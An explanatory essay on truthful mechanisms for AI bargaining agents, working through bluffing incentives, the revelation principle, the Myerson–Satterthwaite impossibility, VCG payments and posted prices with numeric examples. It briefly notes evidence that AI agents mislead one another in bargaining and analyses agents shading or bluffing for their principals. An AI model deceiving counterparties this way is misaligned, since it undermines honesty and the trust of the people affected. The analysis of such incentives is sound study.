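# Truthful mechanisms as a replacement for bluffing between AI bargaining agents, and the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit

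## Why bargaining agents bluff, and what would replace it

A truthful mechanism is a fixed rule for settling a deal under which each side does best by honestly stating what the deal is worth to it. The idea comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules that lead self-interested people to a result the designer wants. The simplest case has one buyer, one seller and one good. The buyer's reservation price, called its value, is the most it would pay. The seller's reservation price, called its cost, is the least it would accept. Each side knows only its own. When the value exceeds the cost, a sale at any price in between leaves both sides better off, and the value minus the cost is called the gains from trade.

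Haggling gives both sides a reason to hide these numbers, and often to misstate them. A buyer who would pay up to $80 says that $50 is the limit. Bluffing shifts money from one side to the other, and occasionally prevents a sale that would have benefited both. Software agents that bargain for a person or a firm (their principal) have the same incentive to bluff. Unlike most people haggling at a market stall, they could instead give their true numbers to a mediator, or compare them under encryption or inside sealed hardware, and accept the result of a published rule. There are fairly exact answers to whether a rule can make honesty the best strategy in that setting, and how many mutually beneficial sales it must give up to do so.

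### What candour costs

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, independently. Both sides know these odds, which economists call the prior. Each side reports a price. If the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two reports. Otherwise, they don't trade.

Hagglers often split the difference without being told to. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models traded employees' belongings on their behalf. One agent asked about $75 for an old folding bicycle, another offered $55, and they settled on $65. The buying agent had begun by telling the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend.

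Now take a buyer with a value of $80 who faces an honest seller, and let the buyer report some price *b*. The seller's cost falls below *b* with probability *b*/100. Among the sellers who do trade, the average cost is *b*/2, so the average price is halfway between *b* and *b*/2, or 3*b*/4. The buyer's expected gain is therefore

(*b*/100) × (80 − 3*b*/4).

An honest report of $80 brings a sale 80% of the time at an average price of $60, for an expected gain of $16. The expected gain is highest where 80 − 3*b*/2 = 0, at *b* = $53.33. With that report the buyer trades only 53% of the time, but at an average price of $40, for an expected gain of $21.33. An honest buyer earns almost nothing on sales with sellers whose costs are close to $80. Lowering the report slightly gives up those sales and reduces the price on all the others.

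This reduces the honest seller's expected gain from meeting this buyer from $16 to $7.11. Of the $8.89 the seller loses, the buyer gains $5.33. The remaining $3.56 is the value lost when sales fail because the seller's cost is between $53.33 and $80.

A seller can do the same sum, of course. One pair of habits fits together: the buyer reports two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and the seller reports two thirds of its cost plus $25. If either side follows its half, the other can do no better than follow its own, which makes the pair an equilibrium. The expected gains of the $80 buyer then look like this:

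| | Seller reports honestly | Seller follows the equilibrium habit |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer reports $80 | $16.00 | $11.34 |
| Buyer makes its best reply | $21.33 (reports $53.33) | $15.13 (reports $61.67) |

The buyer does worse by being honest in both columns. It does better when both sides are honest ($16.00) than when neither is ($15.13), but it cannot bring about mutual honesty alone. Buyers with values above about $85 are an exception. They do slightly better when both sides misreport, because they seldom lose a sale and still get the lower price.

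A buyer that reports $53.33 is not necessarily lying. Offering less than it would pay is shading, which becomes a bluff only if the buyer claims the offer is its true limit. The difference matters morally and perhaps legally, but shading and bluffing prevent the same sales. A ban on lying would therefore not reduce the loss, because an agent could still offer $53.33 and decline to discuss its limit.

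### The lawyers' rule and the search for norms

The usual model for tolerating bluffs comes from the American Bar Association (ABA), whose Model Rules serve as a template for state codes of legal ethics. Rule 4.1 forbids lawyers to knowingly make "a false statement of material fact or law" to a third person. Comment 2 exempts most haggling, because estimates of price or value and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement do not ordinarily count as statements of material fact (quoted in Dolak, *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*). A formal ABA opinion of 2006 adds negotiating goals and willingness to compromise to these exemptions, according to The Law for Lawyers Today's *Must lawyers always tell the truth even when negotiating settlement agreements* (2024).

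This tolerance does not cover every bluff. ABA Journal's *Rules of the Game* opens its account of the same opinion with the owner of an old car who tells a buyer that somebody else has already offered more. This is ordinary haggling between laymen, but in Dolak's reading, a lawyer who invented or inflated a rival offer would break the rule and might also face a claim of fraud. So a lawyer may say "my client won't take less than $70" when the client would take $40, but may not say "we have $70 from someone else" when there is no such bid.

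Dolak reports several defences of this arrangement. One is that a client's bottom line is an intention rather than a fact, and shifts with what the client thinks the other side will pay. That may be true of a settlement figure, but it poorly describes the buyer above, whose value stays at $80 whatever the seller has in mind. The stronger defence is that such misstatements are very hard to detect, so a lawyer who scrupulously avoided them would put the client at a serious disadvantage. The table above shows the same disadvantage. This defence justifies bluffing only while the disadvantage lasts, so it would not apply under a trading rule that removed it.

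Not every lawyer accepts the permission. One of Dolak's correspondents held that a lawyer asked for the client's limit must say only that the information is confidential. Adding a mediator does not by itself make the numbers true, because the permission also covers what lawyers tell private mediators. Only a judge who mediates a settlement is owed the stricter standard that applies in court.

This now matters outside law schools because software has begun to negotiate. *Anthropic's AI Debate Exposes Consumer Rights Blind Spot* (Kern, 2026) describes agents that research purchases, compare offers and negotiate for consumers, and gives the example of CarEdge, a company that offers automated negotiation to car buyers. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents for 69 employees bargained over more than 500 items for a week. They closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, negotiating in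 plain language with no set protocol and without consulting the employees.

The Financial Times reported in October 2026 that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting a reasonable outcome (summarised in Swedish in Colliander, 2026, *AI ska förhandla din lön*). The bargaining ranges from shop prices and customer-service disputes to salaries. Anthropic had considered having users sign a document, much like a power of attorney, setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. It was also weighing how often an agent should check back with its user, and how to make it wary of other agents without making it "paranoid". A Chinese account of the same story, 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), reports that the company is working on "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times.

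Norms of this kind would govern how an agent behaves while haggling, but they would not obviously change how much its skill affects the price. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Anthropic's stronger model, Opus, did the selling, and for $38 when the weaker Haiku did. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair as the others did. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up with books, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. Colliander notes that telling an agent to be ruthless improved its result by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus helped six times as much. Under a truthful mechanism, a more capable agent would have little advantage, since its best move would be to state a number that its principal already knows or ought to know.

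### Rules under which software would not lie

Computer scientists took up this idea long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin asked how programs with different owners would reach agreements. Their paper *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* (1994) presented the question to a general AI readership, and their book *Rules of Encounter* (1994) set out the research programme at length.

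*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) starts from the difference between systems whose agents all have one designer and systems whose agents have several. A single designer can impose good behaviour on every agent. The paper addresses the other case, such as computers of the rival telephone companies AT&T and MCI trying to balance their traffic. Nobody can dictate the preferences of all those agents. At best, somebody can choose the rules of the encounter so that selfish agents benefit from acting well. The agents in *Project Deal* were all Claude, so one company could in principle have trained every one of them to be candid, but an open market will mix the products of competing firms. Even in that office experiment, one employee had told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first".

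Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that lying cannot help in one kind of bargain if two conditions hold. In this bargain, each agent has a list of tasks, such as deliveries, and two agents can save effort by redistributing them. An agent might lie by hiding a delivery or inventing one. The first condition is that costs are "concave", which means roughly that an extra batch of tasks adds less to a larger workload than to a smaller one contained in it. The second is that deals are all-or-nothing, so one agent does everything and a lottery decides which. Under a looser condition on costs, where combining two workloads never costs more than doing them separately, lying can help again. The useful lie is then often a decoy, an invented task that the agent could really produce if someone demanded to see it.

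These theorems do not carry over to haggling about a price. The two couriers in such a model agree on what any set of deliveries would cost, and hide only which deliveries they have. When haggling, a buyer hides how much the good is worth to them, which the seller can't inspect. This part of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's work also did not rely on payments between the agents. Earlier work by Ephrati and Rosenschein had used payments in the form of the Clarke tax, a voting procedure that gives agents a reason to be honest by charging them for their influence on the outcome. However, the tax has to leave the group and is wasted, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe as the price of stability.

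### Four things to want from a mechanism

A mechanism for one buyer and one seller should ideally have four properties. The first is that it is truthful, or *incentive compatible*, meaning that an honest report is each side's best choice. With a posted price, for example, a platform announces $50 in advance, and the good is sold only if both sides accept. The $80 buyer cannot lower the price by claiming a value of $60, and would lose the sale by claiming $40. Honesty is best here whatever the other side does, which economists call dominant-strategy incentive compatibility. Bayesian incentive compatibility is weaker and requires only that honesty be best on average when the other side is honest. The midpoint rule fails even that, as the $21.33 shows.

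The mechanism should be voluntary, or *individually rational*, so that neither side, knowing its own reservation price, expects to lose by taking part. A $10 entry fee breaks this condition for a buyer whose value is $5. The mechanism should also be unsubsidised, or *budget balanced*. A platform that charges the buyer $55 and pays the seller $65 fails this condition because it needs $10 of outside money for every sale.

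Finally, the mechanism should be *efficient*, meaning that trade happens whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost, and only then. The posted price of $50 is not efficient. If the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's cost is $60, a trade would create $20 for them to share, but the seller refuses to sell at $50 and the $20 is lost.

Under the *revelation principle*, a truthful mechanism that asks agents for their reservation prices can reach any outcome that haggling reaches in equilibrium. In theory, then, a long exchange of offers can't do better than the best one-shot rule of this kind, even if the agents make fifty proposals in a second, plead, stall and threaten to leave. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the principle, in 1973. Several economists then independently extended it to settings where each side knows only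 probabilities about the other's private information, and Roger Myerson gave it its most general form.

The proof builds the shading into the rule. A mediator asks each side for its true number and does the misreporting from the table's equilibrium for them, turning a value *v* into 2*v*/3 + $8.33 and a cost *c* into 2*c*/3 + $25. It then applies the midpoint rule to the results. The mediator therefore allows a sale only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least $25, at a price of (*v* + *c*)/3 + $16.67. A buyer with a value of $80 and a seller with a cost of $40 trade at $56.67, just as they would have done by shading for themselves. The buyer has no reason to tell the mediator $70 instead, because the mediator would then enter $55 in place of $61.67. The buyer could already have reported $55 under the old rule, where it was a worse choice.

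The same method works for a negotiation of any length, provided the mediator knows each side's equilibrium strategy and can play it out. This is why theorists can study truthful mechanisms alone. If no truthful mechanism reaches an outcome, no equilibrium of any bargaining procedure does. Theorists can also find the best truthful rule and then "translate back", in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' phrase, to something more like a real market.

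This approach has two problems. The mediator's formulas hold only for the prior they came from, so if that prior is wrong about how much buyers value the item, the mediator would shade by the wrong amount and honest reporting would no longer be the best strategy. A mechanism can also have more than one equilibrium. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on the 2007 economics award illustrates this difficulty with double auctions, some of whose equilibria involve very little trade. In an extreme case under the midpoint rule, every buyer always reports $0 and every seller always reports $100. No one can then gain by changing their report alone, and nothing is ever sold.

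The principle also does not cover agents that are out of equilibrium. Two programs that both happen to be honest under the midpoint rule would complete every worthwhile sale. But their honesty would last only until one of their owners did the calculation that gives $21.33, so it is not a good reason to leave them to haggle. There is already evidence that AI agents mislead one another in bargaining.

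The translation also preserves any flaws in the haggle. If the $80 buyer meets a seller with a cost of $60 and both tell the truth, the mediator must still refuse the sale, because the $20 gap is less than the $25 its rule requires. If the mediator allowed the sale, buyers and sellers would again have reason to misreport. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised mechanism can complete every sale in which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost.

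## Why no protocol can guarantee every worthwhile trade

William Vickrey showed in 1961 that no procedure for negotiating a trade can make honesty a dominant strategy, do without outside money and always leave the goods with whoever values them most. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet later found that a procedure can meet all three conditions if honesty only has to be best on average, against an opponent who is also honest. But under their procedure, someone who already knew what the good was worth to them might expect to lose by taking part, and would then stay away. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, even with the weaker honesty condition, no procedure can meet all three conditions and also ensure that nobody expects to lose by taking part.

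### What the theorem assumes

The theorem concerns one buyer, one seller and one indivisible good. The buyer's value can lie anywhere in a continuous range, and so can the seller's cost. The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale will be worthwhile. The value and the cost are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to the other. What the good is worth to one side also does not depend on anything the other side knows.

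Each side values every extra dollar equally, so an even chance of gaining $20 is worth exactly $10 to them. They decide whether to take part after learning their own number but before learning the other's, and no outsider puts money in. Under these conditions, a mechanism that is incentive compatible and individually rational cannot also be efficient, even if honesty only has to be best on average.

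The buyer and seller whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $100 meet every one of these conditions. The result holds whether their mechanism has to break even on each sale or only on average. *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere, 2000) points out that traders who care only about expected money can absorb the surpluses and shortfalls from individual sales between them without being worse off on average.

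### The price of an honest answer

The proof starts from a buyer's incentive to report slightly less than its true value. In any truthful mechanism, a buyer who values the good at $80 could report $79. It would then get the good as often as a buyer whose true value is $79 and pay the same amount, but each purchase would be worth $1 more to it. If a report of $79 brings a sale 79% of the time, the $80 buyer could do 79 cents better on average than the $79 buyer by making the same report. An honest report must give the $80 buyer at least that advantage, or it won't report honestly.

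The comparison also works in reverse. If a report of $80 brings a sale 80% of the time, the $79 buyer could copy the $80 buyer and end up only 80 cents worse off than it. The difference between their expected gains must therefore lie between 79 and 80 cents. With smaller steps the two bounds close in on each other, so the buyer's expected gain rises with its value at a rate equal to its chance of trading. Write P(t) for the chance that a buyer with value t gets the good. An honest buyer with value v then expects

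(the expected gain of the lowest-value buyer) + ∫ P(t) dt, taken from the lowest value up to v.

The algebra takes only a few lines in the Ohio State University lecture notes *Myerson and Satterthwaite, "Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading," JET 1983*.

Prices do not appear in this formula. The designer's choice of which pairs will trade determines the honest buyer's expected gain, apart from a constant that is the same for every buyer. A different payment schedule can change only that constant.

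Now suppose that trade is efficient, so a buyer with value t buys from every seller whose cost is below t. In the running example, this happens t% of the time. The formula then gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/200, or $32 for the $80 buyer. Economists call this gain an *information rent*. The buyer receives it because nobody else knows its value, and it would understate that value if telling the truth earned it any less.

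A buyer with a value of $80 has a worthwhile deal with 80% of sellers, and its value exceeds their costs by $40 on average, so its trades create $32 when averaged over all sellers. Giving the buyer all $32 leaves nothing for the seller. The midpoint rule gives an honest buyer only half, $16, which is why the buyer prefers to report $53.33.

The same argument applies to sellers. A seller with a cost of $40 could pose as one with a cost of $41. Working down from the highest cost shows that the $40 seller must receive an expected gain of at least (100 − 40)²/200 = $18, which is again the entire expected surplus from its sales.

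So each side must receive the entire gain from trade. Averaged over all values and costs, that means $16.67 for the buyer and $16.67 for the seller, but efficient trade produces only $16.67 in total. The average shortfall is therefore $16.67 per encounter, or $33.33 per sale, since only half of all encounters should end in a sale. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) likewise describes the theorem as showing that, under efficient trade, the two sides' information rents add up to more than the gains from trade.

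### The shortfall for any pair of priors

The same calculation works for other priors. Let F_B(t) be the probability that the buyer's value is t or less, and F_S(t) the probability that the seller's cost is t or less. Letting a buyer with value t trade more often raises the expected gain of every buyer with a higher value, since they could all act as if their value were t. Those buyers are a share 1 − F_B(t) of all buyers. Under efficient trade, a buyer with value t trades with probability F_S(t). The buyers' average rent is therefore the integral of (1 − F_B(t)) × F_S(t) over the range of possible values.

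For sellers, the two factors swap roles. A seller with cost t sells with probability 1 − F_B(t), and sellers with lower costs, a share F_S(t), could copy it. Sellers' average rent is the integral of the same product, F_S(t)(1 − F_B(t)), over the range of possible costs.

The gains from trade lead to this product a third time. A sale by a $40 seller to an $80 buyer creates one dollar for each dollar mark between 40 and 80. The mark at t lies between the cost and the value with probability (1 − F_B(t)) × F_S(t), so the expected gain is the integral of that product over all prices. The mechanism owes the two rents and has one gain to pay them with. Subtracting leaves only the stretch where the ranges overlap:

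shortfall = ∫ (1 − F_B(t)) × F_S(t) dt, taken from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost.

Both factors are positive throughout the overlap, so the shortfall is positive too, which proves the theorem. In the running example, the integral of (1 − t/100) × (t/100) from 0 to 100 is the same $16.67.

When the ranges of costs and values only partly overlap, the shortfall is smaller than the total gain but can still be large. Suppose costs are spread evenly from $0 to $60 and values from $40 to $100. A sale is then worthwhile in 94% of encounters, with an expected gain of about $40.37 and a shortfall of $13.70 per encounter. Buyers with values just above $40 must be able to buy from low-cost sellers for about $40, and other buyers would imitate them if they had to pay much more. Similarly, sellers with costs just below $60 must be able to get about $60 from high-value buyers, and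 other sellers would imitate them if they received much less. The mechanism has to cover the difference, which can be as much as $20 per sale.

A designer can apply this test to any trading rule, not only the efficient one. In the running example, a sale between a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c creates a gain of v − c. It also adds 100 − v to the rents of higher-value buyers and c to those of lower-cost sellers, which leaves 2(v − c) − 100. A sale with a $60 gap between value and cost leaves a surplus of $20, while one with a $10 gap leaves a shortfall of $80. A rule can use the surplus from wide-gap sales to pay for narrower ones, but there isn't enough to cover the narrowest as well.

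Sales under a truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised rule must therefore produce an average gain of at least $50, whereas efficient trade would average only $33.33. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that the $50 minimum holds for equilibrium bargaining under any rules, provided either side may refuse to take part. In the equilibrium of the midpoint rule, a sale happens only when the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. The average gain is then exactly $50, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no rule can do better in this example.

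### Paying both sides in full

The well-known Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which is related to the Clarke tax that early researchers proposed for software agents, pays both rents in full. The mediator collects both reports and lets the sale go ahead if the buyer's is higher. The buyer then pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value.

Suppose the buyer's value is $80 and the seller's cost is $60. The buyer pays $60, the seller receives $80, and the mediator makes up the $20 difference. The buyer's report helps decide whether there is a sale but doesn't affect the price the buyer pays. Reporting $70 would save it nothing with this seller and would make it miss a profitable purchase from a seller whose cost is $75. Reporting $90 would only add purchases at prices above $80. Similar reasoning applies to the seller, so honesty is best for each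 of them whatever the other does. Trade is efficient, and neither side can lose by taking part.

The only requirement not met is a balanced budget. On each sale, the mediator loses the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, which is exactly the gain the sale creates. This loss averages $16.67 over all encounters, the same figure as before.

Ausubel and colleagues prove the theorem by showing that no other payments can achieve the same trades more cheaply. Any truthful and efficient mechanism gives the two sides the same expected gains as VCG, apart from a fixed amount for each side, so the mediator can only recover its loss by charging a flat fee for taking part. A fee of $8.33 from each side would cover the average loss, but a buyer with value v expects to gain only v²/200, which is less than the fee for any value below about $41. Those buyers would stay away, as would sellers with costs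 above about $59. Even a smaller fee would keep away a buyer whose value is $0, because that buyer gains nothing from the mechanism.

If both sides had to decide whether to join before learning their own values, each would expect $16.67 from the mechanism and would be willing to pay $8.33 to join. The theorem assumes that they can decide after learning them, and changing this assumption is one of several ways to loosen the limit.

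Delacrétaz, Loertscher and Mezzetti (2022), in *When Walras meets Vickrey*, explain the deficit another way. If the buyer values the good at $80, the seller's cost is $60, and everyone knows both numbers, both sides would accept any price from $60 to $80. To make both sides reveal their numbers, the mediator must give each the best price in that range, so the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $80, and the mediator is left with a $20 deficit. They show that the same holds in a larger market for identical goods, where each trader buys or sells at most one. The deficit is then the width of the price range multiplied by the number of goods sold.

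This problem arises in the design of markets for electric vehicle charging. In *Two-Stage Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging with Day-Ahead Reservations*, Su, Ju and colleagues (2025) considered a market in which drivers reserve charging sessions a day ahead and can swap them when their plans change. When they treated each reservation as the driver's property, VCG payments no longer balanced. They instead proposed posted prices for the second day, which need no subsidy but do not guarantee efficiency.

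### Where efficient trade is possible

If the ranges of possible costs and values do not overlap, a single price is enough. Suppose the seller's cost lies between $0 and $50 and the buyer's value between $50 and $100. A mediator can announce a price of $50, and both will accept it. Neither has to report a cost or value, so there is nothing to lie about. If costs stopped at $40 and values started at $60, any price from $40 to $60 would work. The two sides would prefer different prices, but the mediator could choose any of them and the sale would still happen. In the theorem's setting, then, private information prevents efficiency only when it leaves doubt about whether there should be a sale.

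Efficient trade can also be possible when each side has only a few possible numbers. Let the seller's cost be $10 or $60 and the buyer's value $40 or $90, each equally likely, and let a mediator apply these prices:

| | Buyer reports $40 | Buyer reports $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reports $10 | Sale at $40 | Sale at $50 |
| Seller reports $60 | No sale | Sale at $60 |

Every worthwhile sale takes place. An honest $90 buyer pays $50 half the time and $60 half the time, for an expected gain of $35. If it claimed to be a $40 buyer, it would pay only $40 but would buy only half the time, for an expected gain of $25. Similarly, a seller with a cost of $10 expects to gain $35 if it is honest and $25 if it claims a cost of $60. A $40 buyer and a seller with a cost of $60 gain nothing by being honest, but each would lose $15 on average by claiming to be the other type of buyer or seller. Honesty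 is therefore an equilibrium, nobody expects to lose by taking part, and the buyer always pays exactly what the seller receives.

Unlike in the main example, this buyer can't tell a small lie. A $90 buyer cannot claim $89, because everyone knows that its value is either $40 or $90. Its only possible lie is to claim $40, which would lose it half its trades, so a moderate rent is enough to keep it honest. The $90 buyer and the $10 seller each need a rent of at least $25. Each occurs half the time, so these rents average $25 in total, less than the $35 expected gain from efficient trade.

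Two-number cases do not always work out this way. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) uses one in which the cost is $0 or $80 and the value $20 or $100, again with equal chances. The expected gain is again $35, but lying is more tempting because the eager and reluctant buyers' values are $80 apart rather than $50, and so are the sellers' costs. Necessary rents average $40, which is more than the expected gain can cover. If the mediator split the difference, a seller with a cost of $0 would expect $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. The best truthful rule that treats the two sides alike lets an eager trader and a reluctant one deal only five times out of six.

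In *How Pervasive Is the Myerson-Satterthwaite Impossibility?*, Othman and Sandholm used a computer to test how often truthful and efficient mechanisms exist under different priors. They first drew 30,000 random pairs of probabilities for a case where the value was 1 or 3 and the cost 0 or 2, and found that such a mechanism existed for about 85% of them. With evenly spread numbers, the closest match to the running example, a mechanism existed when each side had fewer than five possible numbers, but not with five or more. With bell-shaped priors chosen separately for each side, the share of cases with a mechanism fell from 99% at three numbers per side to 32% at ten.

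These results offer limited reassurance to anyone designing a real protocol. Prices in whole dollars already allow 101 different reports between $0 and $100. Othman and Sandholm also note that many of their successes came from priors under which sales were rarely worthwhile.

Another weakness of the two-number solution is that each side must report in confidence. If a seller with a cost of $10 learned that the buyer had reported $90, it would claim a cost of $60 and collect $60 instead of $50. No choice of prices can fix this. For honesty to be best whatever the other side does, an eager buyer facing a $10 seller must pay no more than the $40 that a reluctant buyer would pay, and an eager seller facing a $90 buyer must receive at least $60. When the two eager traders meet, the mediator would have to supply the difference of at least $20. A protocol that leaks one side's report to the other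 would lose the advantage of having few possible numbers.

Myerson and Satterthwaite give a two-number example of their own, and add that the impossibility returns as soon as the numbers in between have any probability, however small. The resulting loss can be very small, however. Suppose one buyer in a million has a value of $61. Perfect efficiency requires this buyer to trade with a $60 seller. Under the prices in the table, though, the buyer would do better to be treated as a $40 buyer, with an expected gain of $10.50 instead of $6, and so would miss that sale. The mechanism is then no longer perfectly efficient, but it loses only a $1 gain on an encounter that almost never happens. The theorem rules out perfect efficiency but doesn't show how close a mechanism can get to it.

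The problem gets much worse without the theorem's assumption that each side knows what the good is worth to it. The value of a used car to its buyer, for example, may depend on what the seller knows about its condition. Ausubel and colleagues consider an extreme case in which the seller's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, depending on the car's quality, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer. Every sale would be worthwhile. But at a price of $60, only sellers with costs below $60 would sell. Their cars cost them $30 on average and are worth $45 to the buyer, who would therefore lose $15 on average. The buyer would also lose on average at any other price above zero. No truthful and voluntary mechanism can bring about any sales unless the buyer values each car at least twice as highly as the seller does.

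### Honesty, long negotiations and clever agents

The theorem allows for truthful bargaining, though people sometimes read it as ruling this out. A posted price of $50 makes honesty a dominant strategy, and so do VCG payments, so a designer can have both truthful reports and voluntary participation. Without a subsidy, however, no mechanism with both properties can guarantee that every worthwhile sale will happen. The best such mechanism still always keeps at least half of the first-best gains, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*.

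A longer negotiation does not help either, since the revelation principle covers bargaining of any length. Ausubel and colleagues show that when both traders discount the future at the same rate, the proof can treat a sale delayed until it has lost a tenth of its value as a 90% chance of an immediate sale. McAfee notes that bargaining over time can eventually complete every worthwhile sale, but that the delays waste as much as the theorem requires.

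Delay separates eager buyers from reluctant ones only because eager buyers lose more by waiting. Software can make many offers in a second, which seems to remove that loss. If waiting does no harm, a buyer that values the item at $80 can hold out as long as one that values it at $50. Some other risk, such as a real chance that the talks will end without a deal, must then keep the $80 buyer from understating its value.

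The theorem also limits some writers' hopes for AI agents. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that without transaction costs, private deals would bring resources to whoever valued them most. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research chapter, expects AI agents to cut those costs dramatically. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, goes further in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* and imagines personal agents that settle disputes over noise, traffic and building plans in a split second.

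Much of this may well come true, because machines can reduce the work of finding a trading partner, drafting terms and checking that the other side has kept them. But Myerson argues that the need to give people a reason to be honest is also a source of transaction costs. Automating the other work does not reduce this need, which comes from the traders' private information and their freedom to refuse a trade.

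Krier suggests that homeowners who might hold out for absurd sums from a developer should each privately enter the least they would accept. Overstating it, he writes, "just risks killing the deal", because everyone is paid a common clearing price. This argument works only if an owner's number has little effect on that price. In the main example, the $80 buyer who reports $53.33 takes the same risk to get a lower price. With one buyer and one seller, either at least one report affects the price, or the price doesn't depend on the reports and some worthwhile sales fail.

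Today's agents may not be skilled enough for the theorem to describe them well. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a study of bargaining between language models, found that agents with an informational advantage opened more softly and conceded more, and so did not get a better price. Agents like these are not in equilibrium, and might well complete some sales that shrewder bargainers would lose. But their owners would do better with a shrewder agent. As agents get better at serving their owners, their behaviour should move closer to the equilibrium the theorem describes, so the limit could apply more closely to more intelligent agents.

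Better forecasts of the other side's number would not necessarily help either. If forecasting narrowed both the value and the cost to between $45 and $55, the expected gain and the shortfall would both fall to $1.67, so the shortfall would still equal the expected gain. Forecasts help when they separate the two ranges, or when they are so accurate that one side's number is no longer private. A seller who knew the buyer's value exactly could ask for a few cents less, and every sale worth more than those few cents would go through. But the buyer would gain almost nothing from such a sale, so a capable buying agent has good reason to keep its principal's value secret.

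## Choosing the trading rule and counting what it gives up

A designer who accepts the theorem can still choose among several rules, which lose different sales. The benchmark in the running example is first-best, the average gain of $16.67 per encounter under efficient trade.

### Sealed offers at the midpoint

Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed the midpoint rule with sealed offers from both sides in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Assuming that each side's offer rises linearly with its reservation price leads to an equilibrium in which both sides shade their offers.

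Suppose the sellers' asking prices rise in this way from a lowest ask *L*, which comes from a seller with a cost of zero. A buyer that offers *b* then trades with the sellers who ask between *L* and *b*. Their asks average (*L* + *b*)/2, so the average price is (3*b* + *L*)/4, and the chance of a sale is proportional to *b* − *L*. A buyer with value *v* therefore picks the *b* that maximises

(*b* − *L*) × (*v* − (3*b* + *L*)/4).

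The maximum is at *b* = 2*v*/3 + *L*/3.

The seller's problem mirrors the buyer's. If *H* is the highest offer that any buyer makes, a seller with cost *c* does best to ask 2*c*/3 + *H*/3. Setting *c* to zero gives *L* = *H*/3, and setting *v* to $100 in the buyer's rule gives *H* = $66.67 + *L*/3. Solving the two equations gives *L* = $25 and *H* = $75. So the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus $8.33, and the seller asks two thirds of its cost plus $25.

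Buyers with values below $25 and sellers with costs above $75 therefore never trade. Under the formula, a buyer with a value of $10 offers $15, more than the good is worth to it, but it loses nothing because no seller asks for less than $25.

A sale requires a gap of at least $25, which occurs in 28% of encounters, although a sale would be worthwhile in 50%. The lost sales are the least valuable ones and would have created only $11.90 each on average, so the rule still yields $14.06 per encounter, or 84% of first-best. This is the second-best, the most that any truthful, voluntary and unsubsidised rule can reach with this prior.

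### The sales a truthful mediator must refuse

In the truthful version of this equilibrium, the mediator allows a sale only if the buyer's report exceeds the seller's by at least $25. The price is $16.67 plus one third of the sum of the two reports.

A buyer with a value of $60 and a seller with a cost of $45 would both gain from trading at the formula's price of $51.67, but the mediator rejects the sale because the gap between value and cost is only $15. The buyer could have secured this sale by reporting $70. But it has to report before it knows the seller's cost, and reporting $70 would add $3.33 to the price of every sale it would have made anyway. Its expected gain would fall from $6.13 to $5.63.

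Now suppose the mediator let such pairs trade at the midpoint of their reports. A $60 buyer facing an honest seller would then do best to report $35. It would lose the sellers with costs above $35 but pay all the others less, and its expected gain would be $10.81 instead of the $7.69 from honesty. A buyer tells the truth only because understating its value might lose it a sale it wants. The mediator creates that risk by refusing close pairs, so keeping buyers honest means giving up the $15.

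Everyone has to believe that the mediator will refuse sales that the rule forbids. Ausubel and colleagues calculate that in 7 out of 32 encounters, the sealed offers reveal a positive gain of less than $25, and both sides must walk away from a sale that they know would benefit them. In 7 out of 16, at least one side knows from its own number that no sale can happen, which gives it a reason to propose a different rule before anyone makes an offer. Even idle talk before the offers may upset the equilibrium. The revelation principle assumes, among other things, a referee who can stick to the rule after learning everyone's numbers, according to the lecture notes from Ohio State University.

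### Posted prices and the demand for dominant strategies

At a posted price of $50, half of all buyers and half of all sellers accept, so a quarter of encounters end in a sale. The accepting buyers have an average value of $75 and the accepting sellers an average cost of $25. Each sale therefore creates $50 on average, and the rule yields $12.50 per encounter.

This rule loses a different set of sales. The $60 buyer and the $45 seller trade at $50, but a $95 buyer and a $55 seller do not, although their sale would create $40 and the truthful version of the midpoint rule would have allowed it. Small errors in the price reduce the expected gain only slightly. A formula from McAfee gives an expected gain of *p*(100 − *p*)/200 at a price of *p* dollars, which is $12.50 at $50 and $12 at either $40 or $60.

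Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms* that, when the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, posted prices are essentially the only rules that give each trader a dominant strategy. The mediator may draw the price at random, provided the draw does not depend on the traders' reports. Their result needed some technical conditions, which Čopič and Ponsatí (2016) later removed in *Optimal robust bilateral trade*.

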